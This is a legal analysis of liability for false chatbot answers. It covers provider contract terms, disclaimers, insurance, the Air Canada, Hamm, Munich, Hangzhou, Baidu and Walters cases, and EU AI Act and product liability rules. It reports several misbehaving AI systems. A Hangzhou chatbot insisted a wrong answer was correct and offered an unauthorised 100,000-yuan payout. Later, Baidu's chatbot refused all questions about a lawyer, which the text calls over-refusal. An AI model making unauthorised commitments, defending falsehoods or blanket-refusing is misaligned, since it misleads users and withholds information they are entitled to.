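Under standard terms, the retailer's best claim is that a feature failed to work as documented. Suppose OpenAI's documentation specifies that a search setting discards passages below a chosen relevance score, but a fault lets one through. The passage comes from a supplier's contract that entitles the retailer to €80 for late deliveries, and the model generates a reply offering customers the same sum. The retailer would need to show that the setting was on, that the passage scored below the minimum and that the offer was based on it. To do this, it needs logs of the passages,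 their scores and the settings. The retailer has much less to enforce if the documentation only describes a feature as helping to reduce false answers.

The claim fails if the feature was in beta, because OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services. Microsoft lists its groundedness check as a preview feature, so a retailer should read the preview terms before relying on it. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* restrict customers from disclosing some products' output to third parties, which would rule out using those products in a support assistant. The restriction doesn't apply to certain listed models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

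The remedy is different if OpenAI materially reduces the service's functionality with an update. It must notify the customer, who then has five business days to give notice of termination. Under this clause, the customer gets no compensation for false answers before termination.

A large buyer may be able to negotiate a warranty of accuracy. It has to be specific to be worth anything:

> In any month, the system will give unsupported answers to no more than 1% of the 500 test questions attached to this agreement. If it exceeds this rate, the vendor will pay up to €100,000 of the customer's resulting losses, including refunds the customer honours because of a false answer.

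Naming refunds avoids the argument over indirect losses, and the separate limit replaces the 12-month cap. The parties would still have to agree on how to show that the higher error rate caused a loss. Anthropic accepts amendments only in writing signed by both parties, and its terms replace earlier understandings, so a salesperson's email about accuracy would probably not be part of the contract.

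Few providers will sign such a clause for a customer who pays $5,640 a year. OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers has stricter wording on the use of data for training, but even that version leaves the customer solely responsible for evaluating accuracy. A smaller company that sells a complete support assistant is more likely to agree, because it controls the search and the checks as well as the prompt.

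| Situation | What the retailer could recover of €40,000 |
|---|---|
| The model invents the refund and every feature works | Probably nothing |
| A documented OpenAI feature fails and causes the error | At most the past year's payments, about $5,640 |
| The feature that fails is in beta | Nothing under OpenAI's terms |
| OpenAI was grossly negligent, for example by knowingly leaving a serious fault in place | Up to the full loss |
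| The vendor breaks the negotiated warranty above | Up to the full loss |

These are the results under the contracts alone. Some countries' laws limit how far a business can exclude its liability, even if the other party has agreed to the exclusion.

### What a notice to customers can do

Anthropic requires its business customers to warn users not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them independently. Some companies pass the warning on as a contract term, and Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software agreements that repeat it almost word for word. OpenAI's own consumer terms go further. Users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK accept that they use output at their "sole risk", as ConductAtlas quotes the terms. Residents of those places have separate terms, and a retailer that sells in several countries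 may need different wordings too.

A notice fulfils the retailer's duty to Anthropic and may also help it defend against customers' claims. Someone who claims to have relied on a false statement usually has to show that doing so was reasonable, and a clear warning makes that harder. If the retailer corrects the error quickly, some customers will not yet have acted on it. If only 300 of the 500 had acted on it, and the law in their country protected only those who did, the retailer would owe €24,000 instead of €40,000.

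A notice binds a customer as a contract term only if it became part of the contract. Someone who bought a sofa in March did not agree to a notice that first appeared under a chat window in May. A general warning such as "Answers may be wrong" is also weak beside a specific answer such as "You are entitled to €80, and we'll pay it within five days". A tribunal held Air Canada to its chatbot's advice even though the correct policy was on the airline's website.

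Consumer law adds a limit that the retailer cannot remove by contract. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a standard term doesn't bind consumers if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against them. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those limiting a seller's obligation to respect commitments made by its agents. Whether software can be an agent in this sense is unsettled, but a notice releasing the retailer from everything its assistant promised would have much the same effect. Terms must also be in plain language, and consumers get the benefit of any doubt about their meaning.

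A notice therefore works better as help than as a shield:

> You're chatting with an AI assistant, which can make mistakes. Our refund rules are on the returns page. If an answer about money matters to you, you can choose "Confirm with a colleague" and we'll check it before you decide.

The sample wording tells customers what to check and gives them a way to do it. Anthropic's warning about independent checking should still appear with it, since the sample alone may not satisfy that clause.

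### Insurance

The retailer could also insure against losses that the provider won't cover. The usual policy for mistakes in professional work is errors-and-omissions insurance, which pays when someone claims compensation for a loss that the insured company's mistake caused. A furniture shop may not have this cover, since it mainly sells goods. If it does, it should call the insurer before it pays the 500 customers, because many policies don't cover voluntary payments or sums the company owes only because it promised them. Much of the €40,000 might also fall within the excess, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays.

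In spring 2025 the Canadian company Armilla introduced an AI insurance policy, underwritten at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. It covers legal claims against a business whose AI tool has underperformed. Armilla assesses the system beforehand, and the cover depends on how far performance then falls below that initial level. In the company's example, the policy could pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The insurer in effect gives the performance warranty that the provider withholds, but only if someone brings a claim against the business. Errors-and-omissions cover depends on whether the business made a mistake, while this policy also requires a measured decline in performance.

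The timing of the errors therefore matters. If the assistant made all 500 false promises in one month of 10,000 questions, its accuracy would fall by five percentage points. If it made them evenly over ten such months, its accuracy would fall by half a point, which might not count as underperformance. If it had offered the refund since its first day, the starting level would already include the error. In each case, the retailer's main evidence would be the monthly test results it keeps for its own purposes.

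Since then, other insurers have moved to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions of generative AI for general liability policies from January 2026. These would matter little for the refunds, because general liability insurance covers injuries, damaged property and harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion that is more of a problem, because it is meant for errors-and-omissions and directors' policies, among others, and removes cover for claims from almost any use of AI. The retailer should check its policies for such wording at each renewal and tell the insurer that it runs an assistant, because concealing this could give the insurer a reason to refuse payment.

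### Who should carry the risk

Providers have a good argument for leaving the loss with the deployer. The retailer chose to let a model answer questions about refunds. It knows that a false promise of a refund costs more than a false statement about varnish, and it can answer refund questions with fixed text and leave varnish questions to the model. The provider sees none of this. At $0.047 per question, OpenAI's system is also too cheap to include insurance. If one refund answer in a hundred wrongly promised €80, the expected loss would be €0.80 per answer, about 17 times the price. Every customer would pay for that cover, including those who use the model to sort emails. A deployer with full cover would also have less reason to pay for checks.

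Disclaimers like these also appear outside AI. ConductAtlas' *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements* (2026) records the same type of clause at 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks.

But a clause isn't fair just because it is common, and a small retailer can't shop around for better terms when nearly every seller uses the same ones. Only the provider can change the training that rewards guessing. At the AA-Omniscience rates, one leading model would give 472 wrong answers a month to the retailer's open questions, and another would give 32. If providers paid for some of those answers, they would have a financial reason to reduce them, in addition to wanting to do well on tests. Providers can also spread the cost of a rare failure across thousands of customers, and they see failures from all of them, whereas the retailer sees only its own transcripts.

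The providers' argument is stronger for the invented delivery refund, because the retailer could have prevented the loss with a fixed answer. It is much weaker when a check that the provider sells does not work as documented. The deployer has already paid for that precaution, and a cap of one year's fees leaves the provider with little at stake. A fairer contract could make the provider liable for such failures up to several times the annual fee, and leave the deployer responsible for its documents, its prompt and its choice of what to automate. The two would still have to divide some losses. In the failed search setting example, the provider's fault let the supplier's contract through, but the retailer had put that contract in the index.

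## How courts have assigned responsibility for false chatbot statements

The retailer's contract with its provider doesn't bind a customer who acted on a false answer. That customer can sue the retailer, and so can a person or company that the assistant has described falsely. Few such cases have reached judgment, and the courts that decided them applied two different kinds of rule.

In some cases, courts held the company liable because the false statement counted as its own, however carefully it had set up the software. In others, the company was liable only if it had been at fault, for example by skipping a precaution that a careful business would have taken. Suppose a retailer's assistant invents a 90-day return right despite a strict prompt, a grounding check and monthly tests. Those precautions would be the retailer's main defence if liability depended on fault, but they wouldn't help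 under the first approach.

| Decision | Defendant's role | Result | Did liability depend on fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia, 2024 | Deployer | 812.02 Canadian dollars to the customer | Yes |
| Medical practice, Hamm, 2026 | Deployer | Liable | No |
| Google, Munich, 2026 | Provider and deployer | Order to stop, not yet final in June 2026 | No |
| Chatbot company, Hangzhou, 2025 | Provider and deployer | Claim dismissed | Yes |
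| Baidu, Nanjing, 2026 | Provider and deployer | Written apology, no damages | Yes |
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia, 2025 | Provider and deployer | Claim dismissed | Yes |

### Air Canada's chatbot

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy excluded requests made after the trip. The chatbot's reply had linked to the page with that policy.

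Moffatt brought a small claim against Air Canada without a lawyer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements: the company owed the claimant a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement carelessly, the claimant reasonably relied on the statement, and that reliance caused a loss.

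Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal wrote that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". The airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The link to the correct policy didn't change this, because Air Canada couldn't explain why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

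The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Such damages are meant to put customers where they would have been without the false statement, which limits what the retailer would owe. Its assistant wrongly promised 500 customers a refund of the €80 delivery charge, but they had already paid the charge before the promise, so by this test most of them lost nothing by believing the assistant. A customer who meant to return a €900 sofa on day 20 but waited until day 60 because the assistant had promised 90 days would have lost a refund.

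*Moffatt* is the most cited case on chatbots, but it is a weak precedent. Decisions of this tribunal don't bind other courts. Air Canada gave it no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place 19 days before the release of ChatGPT, so an employee, rather than a language model, may have written the false sentence. The airline also relied on its contract terms without supplying them. The tribunal therefore never decided whether a well-drafted term, or evidence of careful testing, could have protected the airline.

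### Liability without fault in Germany

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm has since held a medical practice liable for false commercial claims by its website's chatbot. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, much as the Canadian tribunal had. MME (2026), a Swiss law firm, reports that the court regarded the chatbot as part of the practice's business organisation. Correct programming was no defence, even if the chatbot had learned only from accurate data.

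This ruling is probably the closest to the retailer's situation, because a medical practice is unlikely to have developed its own language model. It rests on unfair competition law, which is mainly meant to stop misleading statements. Competitors and consumer associations can sue under it without showing that any customer lost money. A false claim about a varnish could therefore lead to a lawsuit even if it never cost the retailer a refund.

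The Munich I Regional Court applied a similar rule to Google on 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). The case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's model writes above the search results. In January, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to searches for a Munich publisher's online shop. The overviews for those searches began with "Yes" and linked the publisher to subscription traps and dubious business practices. The model had apparently confused the publisher with other companies. The first source listed was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher.

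Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, and that a search engine becomes liable only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The court disagreed because the overviews evaluated the search results in their own words and structure, and connected the publisher with companies when none of the linked pages did. It therefore treated the overviews as Google's own statements, and whether Google was at fault didn't matter. Vetrugno observes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) that the theory of liability was unusual, though the falsehood was ordinary.

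At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that people are normally liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. The overviews were complete in themselves, gave no indication that they might be unreliable, and would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Google could have compared each overview with the pages behind it, as a grounding check does, but it hadn't shown that it had checked these statements at all.

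The publisher had complained on 2 February, and a similar overview still appeared eight days later. Google had stopped displaying the disputed texts by the time of the ruling. The court issued the order anyway, because Google hadn't signed an undertaking backed by a penalty and couldn't rule out that its software would repeat the claims. Each violation can now cost Google up to €250,000. Xpert.Digital (2026) reported in June that the company intends to appeal.

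Only part of this reasoning fits a business that uses another company's model. Google was responsible for the overviews because it had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and because only Google could influence the algorithms. The retailer also introduces its assistant and offers it to users, but it can't change the model's algorithms. It does control the documents and the checks, and a court could find that sufficient to hold it responsible. If the assistant told a customer that a rival shop sells counterfeit lamps, the retailer would be unwise to rely on its inability to change the algorithms as a defense.

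Under German law, a company ordered to stop making a false statement generally owes damages only if it acted negligently or intentionally, so a careful company may have to withdraw the statement without having to pay for its effects.

### Fault and safeguards in China

In the Hangzhou case, a user asked a chatbot about admission to a university in June 2025 and received wrong information about one of its campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot's replies repeated that the information was correct and offered 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) if it was wrong, an offer nobody had authorised. The replies acknowledged the error only after the user supplied information from the university's website, and then suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan from the company that had developed the model and ran the chatbot.

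The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026) gives the court's reasons for holding that the promise did not bind the company. Software isn't a legal person in Chinese law, so it can't make a promise itself or act as the company's agent. The company hadn't used the model to convey a decision to pay and had never indicated that it would be bound by the model's output. Social and business custom also gave the user no good reason to rely on a randomly generated offer.

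Refunds invented by the retailer's assistant may bind the retailer, because it runs the assistant to convey its own policies and customers normally rely on what a shop's support desk tells them. An offer of €80 for a late sofa is also far more plausible than one of 100,000 yuan for a mistake about a campus. In the United States, a business owner is trying to hold OpenAI to a contract that ChatGPT attempted to sign, according to Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*.

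The user in Hangzhou also claimed compensation for the false information itself. The court classed the chatbot as a service, so strict product liability didn't apply and the user had to prove fault. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the company had to screen strictly for illegal content, warn users prominently that answers might be wrong, and use the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy. The court found it sufficient that the company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and had used retrieval grounding.

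In a comment published with Song and Wu's article, the law professor Cheng Xiao explains that a company that produces illegal content has failed in its duty, whatever it did to prevent this, but that it only has to make reasonable efforts to ensure accuracy. What counts as reasonable can change because the court tied the duty to the state of the technology, so methods that were enough in 2025 may not be enough in 2028. The court also expects more from services in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling.

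The company won partly because of its safeguards, but the claim would have failed even if it had taken no care. The user had no evidence of a missed application or extra costs, and the court found that the false answer hadn't materially affected the user's choice of university.

A judge of the Hangzhou court defends the fault rule by arguing that strict liability at this early stage could discourage innovation. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, disagree, arguing that a company is liable for the mistakes of people it hires to write its summaries, and that excusing the same mistakes by software would reward companies for replacing staff. They accept that liability might make some uses of AI unprofitable. The judge's argument is strongest for a general chatbot that has to take questions on any subject, whereas a shop can restrict its assistant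 to subjects on which the shop knows the answers.

Baidu lost the second Chinese case. In September 2024 Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, searched on Baidu for the length of "lawyer Li Xiaoliang's" prison sentence. NetEase's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026) reports that Baidu's AI answer gave three years for causing an explosion, next to a photograph of Li in a lawyer's robe. The person convicted was someone else with the same name. As in the Munich case, the search contained a false premise, and Li said that Baidu's search suggestions had led to it. A differently worded question about Li's supposed release from prison had produced a correct answer.

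Baidu argued that the technology was at an early stage, that it couldn't have foreseen the error, and that providers of neutral technology should not be liable. The courts rejected these arguments. Baidu's software had combined the text with the photograph rather than just passing on a web page, and the result clearly pointed to Li. Li had also sent Baidu a lawyer's letter about its search results three days before the recorded answer.

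According to Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026), the court ordered Baidu only to apologise in writing, partly because the technology was at an early stage and Baidu had since taken steps to correct the problem. Li had asked for 150,000 yuan for lost work, damages for distress and eight months of apologies on Baidu's home page. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court upheld the decision. Baidu apologised only after Li applied for enforcement, and it has asked for a retrial.

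By September 2026, Baidu's chatbot had stopped answering any questions about Li. Li considers this a new wrong and may sue over it. Blocking a name is the quickest way to stop a false statement about someone, but it is a form of over-refusal because it withholds true information about that person and everyone who shares the name.

The two Chinese results are compatible because the Hangzhou user claimed a financial loss but couldn't prove it, whereas Baidu's answer damaged a lawyer's reputation, which the law protects directly. Experts quoted by Legal Daily say that accusations of crime are a foreseeable danger and that platforms should check them against authoritative databases or several sources, while everyday information needs less checking. The retailer treats refund questions more strictly on the same principle.

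China's Supreme People's Court issued guidelines on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. Beijing Review's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that a company offering an AI service can be liable if someone notifies it of output that infringes a person's rights and it doesn't act in time. Users who deliberately induce a system to produce such output can also be liable.

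### Why the claim against OpenAI failed

*Walters v. OpenAI* arose after the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. As Cai recounts in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, ChatGPT falsely replied that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters, who had never used the chatbot, sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds that were each sufficient.

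The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the reply as fact. ChatGPT had told him it couldn't open the link to the complaint, and OpenAI's terms and interface warned of errors. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was untrue, and he never published it.

Walters also failed to show fault. He argued that it was careless to release a system known to make mistakes. The court answered that this standard would impose liability without fault, and that Walters had no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently. OpenAI had submitted evidence of its work to reduce errors and its warnings to users. As a public figure, Walters also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

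The court's last ground for ruling in OpenAI's favor was that Walters had suffered no loss, which he admitted. He also could not recover punitive damages, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

The case would have been harder for OpenAI if Riehl had believed the reply and printed it. Wolf River Electric, a solar company that sued in Minnesota in March 2025, alleges the kind of harm that Walters lacked. As Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes, the company claims that customers ended their contracts after seeing an AI system's false statement that the state's attorney general was suing it. Most American claims of this kind have ended in dismissals or quiet settlements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), so there are few rulings.

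A furniture shop's assistant has little reason to write about people or other companies, so the instruction to decline anything outside orders, delivery, returns and products is also a simple protection against defamation claims.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement

For English law, the fullest guidance is the *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that explains how existing law applies to new technology. The statement doesn't bind courts. It covers unintended harm, and it matters most when the person harmed has no contract that allocates the risk.

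The law firm Slaughter and May summarises its main conclusions. An employer is liable for its employees' wrongs, but a business isn't liable for a chatbot in the same way, because a chatbot isn't a person. A court would instead ask whether the chatbot was communicating on the business's behalf. If the business implies that everything on its website is authorised, including the chatbot, a court would probably treat the chatbot's statements as the business's own. Someone who passes on text as AI output, without knowing whether it is true, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy, but a retailer could hardly claim not to know its own returns policy.

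Attributing the statement to the retailer doesn't by itself make the retailer negligent. The Taskforce suggests that courts should look for carelessness in the design, testing and deployment decisions that allowed the false output. A decision to leave last year's returns page in the index, or to launch the chatbot without testing it on any knowledge-gap questions, would be much stronger evidence of negligence than a single wrong answer, which would prove little.

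The claimant must also show that the loss wouldn't have occurred without the defendant's act or omission, and that nothing else broke the chain of causation. A deployer probably isn't liable when a malicious person misuses its system, unless the deployer should have prevented the misuse. It can be liable for harm the system causes by acting on its own, unless the harm was unforeseeable. Since providers and independent testers publish rates of fabricated output, a retailer would struggle to argue that a refund invented by its chatbot was unforeseeable.

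A stricter rule can apply when a false statement persuades a customer to buy. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the business then has to prove that it believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to believe it. If a retailer's assistant tells a customer that the return period is 90 days when it is 30, the retailer's tests might give it good grounds to trust the assistant in general. But the retailer knows its own return period, so it can't have believed the statement. How courts will apply this test to generated text is an open question.

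The Taskforce also considers deceit, which requires knowing that a statement is false or being reckless about whether it is true. A retailer that learned of the invented 90-day right but kept the assistant running because sales had risen would risk liability. Liability for defamation depends on who published the statement, and a business that uses AI to make public statements could count as the publisher.

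### Does the deployer always pay?

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) sums up the trend as "You Own What Your Chatbot Says". The rulings from British Columbia and Hamm support this for a business's statements to its own customers. Both courts rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate party. But a business that is responsible for a statement doesn't always owe damages, because a customer who claims negligent misrepresentation still has to prove carelessness, reliance and loss. The known awards are also small. Moffatt received less than a thousand Canadian dollars, Baidu had to apologise, and the Munich publisher got an injunction and most of its legal costs.

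The cases also give little guidance on how to divide responsibility between a provider and a deployer. Google, Baidu, OpenAI and the Hangzhou company each offered the public a service built on their own technology, so none could blame a supplier or a business customer. The tribunal in *Moffatt* never learned who had built the chatbot. Even the Hamm ruling establishes only that the practice was liable for what its chatbot told consumers. Whether such a practice can recover the cost from its supplier depends mainly on their contract.

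Lucia Dorian of the law firm Pinsent Masons expects courts to start by placing the risk on companies that use AI, especially when consumers are affected. She thinks the legal position is more complicated when one company develops the tool and another uses it. The experts quoted by Legal Daily propose that each company's duty depend on how far it could control the system, foresee the harm and intervene.

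On that test, the retailer would be responsible for an outdated page in its index, since only it could delete the page. The provider would bear more responsibility if it changed the model without notice and the new version failed to follow instructions to decline. Responsibility is harder to assign when the model invents a 90-day right even though the retailer has configured everything sensibly. Either company could have done more to prevent the error, and no court in these cases had to choose between them. A customer would normally sue the retailer anyway, because the false statement appeared on its website and described its policy.

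### Are documented safeguards a defence?

Safeguards helped the defendants in Hangzhou and Georgia, where liability depended on fault. They are no defence to the German orders to stop, and they wouldn't help if the assistant's statement became a term of the sale. A customer who buys a sofa after reading "you have 90 days to return it" could argue that the return period was part of the deal, and a business that breaks a contract term is usually liable however careful it was. The courts did not test this argument in any of the six decisions.

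Even under a fault rule, the safeguards have to match the danger. Baidu's answer linked to a source, but the source was about the wrong person. The general warning and retrieval grounding that satisfied the Hangzhou court might be enough for the retailer on questions about varnish, but they would be weaker evidence of care on refunds, where it could easily have used fixed answers.

A business's test records can also be used against it. In the retailer's tests, the eager configuration would have given 676 wrong answers a month and the cautious one 132. The retailer's own spreadsheet would be evidence that it knew of a safer option if it had launched the eager version to keep customers happier, or that it had measured the risk and reduced it if it had launched the cautious one. Testing is still worthwhile, because a company that never tested would have no evidence to offer in its defence, and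 Air Canada had none.

A warning can also make it less reasonable to rely on an answer. ChatGPT's warnings mattered in *Walters* because they concerned the specific document Riehl had asked about. Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of the airline's website was less reliable than another. A disclaimer under the retailer's chat window could give customers such a reason, but the retailer would then have to argue that they shouldn't have believed its own support desk. According to Bloomberg Government's article, disclaimers alone are not enough.

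A company's response to a complaint can matter under either kind of rule. The Munich court left open whether Google had to check an overview before anyone complained, but held that Google should have checked it once the publisher complained. Under the Chinese guidelines, a company can be liable for acting slowly after a notice, and American courts may treat slow action as evidence of recklessness. The retailer should therefore record when each complaint arrived, who looked into it and when the false answer stopped. The lawyer Ivy Liang also advises companies to keep incident logs and every past version of their warnings and terms. Without the past versions, the retailer can't prove what wording a customer saw on the day of the false promise.

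## What statutes and regulators require of providers and deployers

Courts have not yet had to divide a loss between a model's developer and a business that built on the model, but legislators have begun to assign duties to each. The labels in these laws can mislead. A furniture shop with a chatbot can be a "provider" under the EU's AI Act and the "manufacturer" of software under the EU's new product liability rules, though neither law makes the shop pay for a refund right that its chatbot invented.

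### Who counts as a provider under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, treats a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, separately from an AI system, the finished application that people use. Article 3 defines three roles:

- A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, even free of charge.
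- A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes.
- A downstream provider is the provider of a system that integrates a model, whoever made the model.

A retailer that adds a prompt, a document search and checks to a hosted model, and runs the result on its website under its own name, is probably both the provider and the deployer of that assistant under the EU AI Act. This is because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) equates providers with developers and deployers with users, and a retailer that relied on this shorthand might assume that it is only a deployer.

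| Arrangement | Provider of the model | Provider of the system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer builds an assistant on a hosted model | The model's developer | The retailer | The retailer |
| The retailer subscribes to a finished assistant that carries the vendor's name | The model's developer | The vendor | The retailer |
| Staff draft replies in ChatGPT | OpenAI | OpenAI | The retailer |

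If the vendor's assistant carries the retailer's name instead, the answer is less clear, and the contract should settle who performs the provider's duties.

### What the model's developer must disclose

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to give downstream providers enough documentation to understand each model's capabilities and limitations. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, input and output formats and size limits, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers of most open-source models are exempt.

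The list doesn't include a rate of fabricated output, so the retailer can receive everything on it without learning whether the model guesses on 4% or 59% of the questions it can't answer. The retailer could argue that a tendency to guess is a limitation the developer has to explain, but the Act doesn't set a format or a test for this.

### When a chatbot becomes high-risk

The Act's strictest duties, including one to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, cover only "high-risk" systems. The list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether a person is creditworthy, but not answering questions about sofas. Under Article 25, a business takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on such a system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The retailer would probably fall under this article if it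 let its assistant decide which customers may pay in instalments.

The model's developer would then have to agree in writing with the retailer on the information, technical access and other help it will supply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, made breaches of this duty subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so such a retailer with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000.

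### Disclosure duties and dates

Under Article 50, the provider of a chatbot must design it so that people learn, by the start of their first interaction, that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If the retailer builds its own assistant, the retailer has this duty.

Providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form, though the mark doesn't make the text more accurate. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) advises businesses to make sure the systems behind their chatbot responses comply. The retailer will probably depend on the model's developer for the marking technique, so it should ask whether the marks survive when its own software reformats a reply.

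The July amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but not the duty to disclose a chatbot:

| Duty | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, in a softer form since 27 July 2026 |
| Documentation from the model's developer | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
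| Machine-readable marking of output | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

Under the softer training duty, the retailer must still help the employees who run the assistant understand it, but does not have to guarantee that any of them reaches a particular level of understanding.

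Supervision is also split between the European Commission and national authorities. The Commission supervises general-purpose models, and its AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the model, such as ChatGPT. National authorities normally supervise a retailer that builds on another company's model. If an investigation into a false answer extended from the retailer's prompt to the model's training, it would probably need both the national authority and the Commission.

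None of these AI Act duties makes a false answer from an ordinary support assistant unlawful in itself. If a retailer labelled its chatbot, trained its staff and marked its output, it would not breach the Act just because the chatbot invented a 90-day return right. What the customer is entitled to would depend on consumer and contract law.

### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products, including software, even if the manufacturers were not at fault. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December in May 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products.

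A product launched under the old rules, such as an assistant a retailer launched in 2025, can come under the new ones if it is substantially modified, including through a software update. Where safety law sets no other test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. Letting the retailer's assistant start to answer questions about medicines might qualify, but correcting a typing error in its prompt wouldn't.

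The directive covers only some kinds of damage: death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. Three errors show where the limits lie:

| Error | Loss | Kind of damage covered? |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacy's assistant gives a parent the adult dose of a painkiller for a small child | Hospital treatment | Yes |
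| The retailer's assistant wrongly states that a varnish resists red wine, and a customer's table stains | A €400 repair | Yes |
| The retailer's assistant invents a 90-day return right, and a customer misses the real deadline | A €900 refund | No |

The missed refund is a pure economic loss, meaning the customer lost money without any injury or damage to property. The recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) exclude such losses unless another law covers them. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to establish for a wider range of losses, but withdrew it.

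The varnish answer, the harmless example so far, is thus closer to strict liability than the costly refund promise. The old rules excluded property damage below €500. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) points out for small software makers that this threshold disappears. Even a €400 repair could therefore lead to a claim.

### Is a false answer a defective product?

The recitals create an obstacle for both the child's parent and the owner of the stained table. They treat software, explicitly including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. But information is not a product, so the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. A defendant will argue that the assistant worked normally and only its words were wrong. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held under the old directive that a wrong health tip did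 not make a printed newspaper a defective product.

The parent can reply that the software generated the dose, whereas an e-book's text exists before anyone opens it. The new directive's recitals also describe software as able to cause damage "through its execution", and hold a manufacturer responsible if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. This argument seems strongest when the assistant calculates a dose from the child's weight, and weakest when it accurately repeats an incorrect leaflet. No court has yet ruled on this under the directive.

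If the assistant counts as the product, it is defective when it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A notice that answers may be wrong doesn't settle whether it is defective, because warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The court also has to consider foreseeable use, and it is highly foreseeable that a parent will ask a pharmacy's assistant about a dose.

### Who pays, and who has to prove what

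The pharmacy would count as the assistant's manufacturer, since the definition includes a business that develops a product for its own use. The hosted model is probably a component, a term that covers software and connected digital services. If the model made the assistant defective, the model's developer is liable too. If that developer is outside the EU, the importer and the developer's authorised representative in the EU can also be liable.

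Suppose the child's treatment and other losses come to €30,000. Liability is joint and several, so the parent can claim the full amount from either company without finding out which one caused the error. If the pharmacy pays, it can try to recover a share from the developer under national law. No contract can reduce what either company owes the parent. This protection covers only the injured person, so the developer may still invoke its liability cap against the pharmacy. A cap of about $5,640, the year's fees in the retailer's case, would leave the pharmacy with most of the loss.

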